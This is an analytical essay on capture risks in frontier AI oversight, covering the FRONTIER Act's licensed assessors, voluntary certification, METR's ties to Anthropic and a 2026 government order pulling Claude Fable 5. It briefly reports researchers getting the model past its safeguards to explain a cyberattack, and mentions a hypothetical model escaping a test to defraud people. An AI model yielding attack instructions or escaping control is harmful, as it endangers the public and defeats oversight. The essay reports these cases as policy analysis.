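The agency also has to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of them have worked at one of a handful of companies. They still have friends there, and some own shares. Many will expect to return to industry for a much higher salary. An examiner who hopes to work at Google in two years could give Google the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

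Standards can also favor the leading companies. The X account amuse warns that rules based on the habits of today's leading laboratories could recognize only their way of working as responsible. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill with three tiers of duties, would require large developers to explain how their safety plans incorporate widely accepted industry practices. The leading companies established many of those practices. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, prototyped one of them, a policy of adding safeguards as a model's measured abilities grow, and many developers have since adopted versions of it.

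This may well be a good policy. But a startup that controlled risk another way, such as by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training data, would have to persuade an examiner used to different methods.

### What the safeguards cost

Governments have standard defenses against capture, but each has a price.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A waiting period between jobs at the agency and in the industry | Officials who go easy on a past or future employer | Experts may turn down a job that shuts them out of their own field |
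| A ban on owning shares in AI companies | Officials who profit from their own decisions | Recruits may have to sell most of what they own |
| A limit on the proportion of staff from the industry | An agency that thinks like the companies | Fewer people who know how frontier models are built |
| Written reasons for each refusal | Hidden favoritism | Time, and the reasons may reveal how to misuse the model |
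| Appeal to a court | Arbitrary decisions | Delay, and judges who may know little about AI |
| A government testing laboratory | Dependence on the companies' own tests | A large and steady budget |
| Several competing assessors | A single slow or biased gatekeeper | Developers can pick the most lenient one |

The budget may be the hardest of these to secure. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have authorized $100 million a year through fiscal 2029 for CAISI, the federal testing center, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. But Congress does not always fund the agencies it says it supports. Ball cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties backed the controls, yet the bureau lacked money and relied on outdated computer systems. He concedes that the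 American and British AI safety institutes managed to hire able experts despite the limits on government pay.

### A public licensing body

The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in 2023 would have created an independent oversight body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. The body could audit license applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework, a short outline, did not specify who would appoint the members or how quickly they would have to decide on applications.

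In September 2025 the same senators introduced a more limited bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not create a license, because developers would have to take part in the testing but would not have to pass. The department would later propose permanent rules to Congress, and those rules could include licensing.

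Gottheimer's November 2026 bill gives the review to the National Security Agency. According to amuse on X, he has said that outside audits alone are not enough. The agency knows a lot about cyberattacks and has access to classified information about threats. But it works in secret, so a developer might never learn exactly why reviewers objected to its model, and outsiders couldn't check whether a rival had received easier treatment.

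Stan reported that Senate negotiators were still arguing in September about who should run the tests. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was leading the talks with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would let a company go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts.

A public agency with the power to refuse licenses could shut out any company it reviewed. Companies the agency didn't know would be at risk, and so would any that had quarreled with the administration. A court could overturn a plainly unfair refusal, but a startup might run out of money before the court ruled.

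A queue could form even if the agency treated everyone fairly. Suppose it can review three models a month and developers submit four. The backlog grows by one model a month, so after a year 12 models are waiting and the next applicant waits four months. Gottheimer's deadline would prevent long waits, but some models would reach the public before their review was finished, so the shortage of reviewers would threaten safety instead of competition.

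### Licensing the assessors instead of the developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that judge whether an AI developer is adequately controlling catastrophic risks. Developers themselves would not need a license, and an IVO could not forbid a release.

An organization that wanted a license would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors, how it would get developers to fix problems and how it would keep up with new technology. The under secretary could approve it only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. The process would then work like this:

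1. A very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to the company's records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the government at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the IVO's recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.
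5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

The bill sets no specific penalty for a developer that ignores a recommendation, although Commerce's regulations might require corrective action in some cases. The standard is also vague. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest IVOs could disagree about whether a model meets that standard, since one might count future medical discoveries as a benefit and the other might consider them too speculative.

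The Commerce Department would write most of the conflict-of-interest rules. The bill requires IVOs to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for industry ties. It is more specific about the auditors who check each year whether a large developer follows its own safety plan. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The bill doesn't spell out the same bans for IVOs, although their job is more important.

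An IVO would lose its license if it stopped being independent, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, it could keep the license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. These rules would give IVOs a good reason to be strict.

IVOs have a reason to be lenient because the developers they assess are their customers. King argues that competition will reward good work, because no developer wants an assessor that charges more or is known to be slow or incompetent. But developers might also avoid one known to be harsh. The bill also shields IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct, so the main deterrent to leniency is the threat of losing their license. If there were only three IVOs, the under secretary might hesitate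 to close one and leave its clients without an assessor.

The requirement to hire an IVO would rarely shut out a newcomer, because it applies only to the bill's top tier, very large developers. Incumbents, however, might have to wait for an IVO to have room for them. The requirement would take effect no earlier than a year after Commerce licensed the first IVO with room for a client. That year would start for every very large developer even if the IVO could take only one of them, and the bill makes no exception for a company that can't find an IVO.

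A shortage of qualified assessors could indirectly hurt smaller challengers. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders. If assessing one company took eight people, an organization of that size could serve three companies and do nothing else. Developers in the middle tier don't need an IVO, but their yearly auditors must also have access to experts in frontier safety. The largest companies might already have hired most of those experts.

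The bill's sponsors anticipated a shortage of IVOs, so Congress's Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many there were, how much work they could take on, what kept new ones out of the market and whether they were independent. The commentary from amuse on X calls this review "useful and late", since it would describe a concentrated market only after one had formed. It suggests publishing waiting times and letting developers take their evidence to a new assessor, so that they wouldn't have to repeat a year of work.

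### Private governance that companies can decline

Ball's proposal also relies on licensed private bodies, but developers could choose whether to seek certification from them. A government commission would license several bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer that met one body's standards would receive a certificate and have to pass an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue it for harm others caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

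He took the idea largely from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. King traces the FRONTIER Act's IVOs to the same paper. Although an incumbent's co-founder helped develop the idea, the House bill puts its heaviest duties on incumbents.

Ball tries to deter developers from choosing the most lenient body by tying their protection from lawsuits to that body's license. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lax body, and a model from B causes a disaster that the body should have prevented. The commission can then revoke the body's license, and both companies lose their protection. A therefore has a reason to avoid the lax body in the first place.

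The threat to revoke a lax body's license may be less credible if that body has certified all the largest developers. Revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission would face heavy pressure not to do it.

A developer without a certificate could still legally release its models. If certifiers were scarce, a newcomer waiting for a certificate would lack some legal protection but could keep selling. Large customers and insurers might insist on a certificate, though, which would make certification much less voluntary. Open-weight developers could benefit from a certifying body with standards designed for them. Ball thinks ordinary liability would be particularly hard on them, because a closed developer can always add protections that open-weight developers can't.

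For someone worried about extinction, the scheme's main weakness is that the most reckless company could decline to take part and risk only lawsuits. The protection from liability also covers only misuse by others. Ball thinks a developer could and probably should be liable if its model escaped during a test and started defrauding people.

### Whether METR is independent of Anthropic

Both private designs need assessors who know frontier AI well but don't depend on the companies that build it. METR is among the best-known candidates, and its relationship with Anthropic shows how hard this is.

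In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access and would publish its findings. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

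*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Critics have since added other claims of varying strength.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to give up the audit. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, so the disagreement is over whether disclosure is enough.

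The writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim without checking it. Moskovitz has said that his foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and that he doesn't benefit from them personally. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker linked to Moskovitz, said the shares did not go to his organization. METR's published list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, but it includes pooled funds and "many others", so it doesn't establish whether METR receives Moskovitz's money.

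A different donor is easier to trace. METR's list includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, but that rule doesn't exclude investors. Still, Tallinn has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, so he might want METR's reviews to be harsh even though a favorable one could raise the value of his shares.

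AI companies give METR free use of their models (what it calls "significant free tokens") for its evaluations and other work. METR would have to pay for this use if the companies stopped offering it for free.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a revolving door among the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which include METR. The head of Guidelight, a member organization, used to advise OpenAI, and a METR board member once advised Transluce. These examples suggest that the supposedly competing assessors know one another well, though neither connects METR to Anthropic.

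Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that an evaluator may soften a report to be invited back, and that the forum's own independence standard can't deal with this problem. He also criticizes the standard for overlooking recent jobs and pending job offers, and for letting an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

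The threat to access seems the most serious of these problems, because METR's work depends on access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage in which METR's parent organization, after testing GPT-4 in 2023, said that a reliable judgment would require the final version of the model and the chance to fine-tune it. METR described its early work with companies as informal pilots.

METR's published work on Anthropic is some evidence of METR's independence. In 2026 it reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic based this judgment mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) also published the original review alongside the updated one and explained the differences. A reviewer that wanted to please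 Anthropic could have left out the size of the survey. But this is one review, and Anthropic chose to allow it.

A law could fix the problem of access to records. The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to open its records to its IVO, although the developer could still hire a different IVO later. It would be much harder to regulate friendships between assessors and the developers' staff. If Commerce disqualified everyone with close friends at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, very few qualified people might remain. METR itself might fail the bill's independence test, which would lengthen the queues for the remaining assessors.

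### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June, with safeguards that blocked some questions about cybersecurity and biology. A limited group of customers got Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to explain how to carry out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI. The article disclosed that Ng sits on Amazon's board.

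On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone that day rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

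The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Anthropic said the order cited national security and officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often done this to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly.

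Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and that the government had given it no detailed written explanation. The company also argued that any sufficiently capable model, including its older Claude Opus 4.8, could have found the same flaw and written an attack.

On 26 June the government let selected government organizations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that weeks of negotiation had brought "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the method Amazon's researchers had found. Fable 5 returned the next day, but some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks.

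The episode counts against the idea that officials with power over AI models will always use it to help incumbents. The order stopped Anthropic, one of the leading companies, from selling its best public model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic may have been targeted. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security noted speculation that the June order was connected to this dispute. The government could have answered that speculation by publishing its reasons for the order.

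But a newcomer would probably have fared worse. Anthropic could keep selling Opus 4.8 in the meantime, while a startup with one model would have had nothing to sell. Anthropic also reached an agreement through direct talks with the commerce secretary. An unknown company might not have got a meeting, and without a published standard it couldn't have worked out what to fix on its own.

The settlement could also help Anthropic in the long run. Lutnick's letter said the company was committed to working with the government on standards for testing the security of AI models. If Commerce writes those standards with Anthropic's help, they may suit Anthropic's models better than other companies' models, even if everyone acts honestly.

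### What emergency orders would change

The FRONTIER Act would replace this kind of improvised order with a written procedure. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the act defines using the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage).

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. At this stage, courts could hear only constitutional claims against the order. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding, and the developer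 could challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

This would have answered some of Anthropic's complaints. Every order would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and list any corrections that would remove the risk. Congress would receive a copy within three days. But the secretary would not have to publish an order unless it was final, so the public might still not have seen one like June's. That dispute lasted 18 days, so it could also have ended before any court could hear it.

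Anthropic's point about other models might not have helped either, because the bill excludes risks from information only if people can already get it from a source other than an AI model.

A small developer would still be at risk of running out of money. A provisional order followed by a single final order could last 135 days, or about four and a half months. A newcomer with $480 million, no other product and costs of $80 million a month would then have enough money left for about six weeks.

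The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That would protect newcomers as well as incumbents from secret orders, but only when the government cites such a risk. An administration that wanted to avoid the hearing and deadlines could give another reason, such as keeping a valuable technology away from China.
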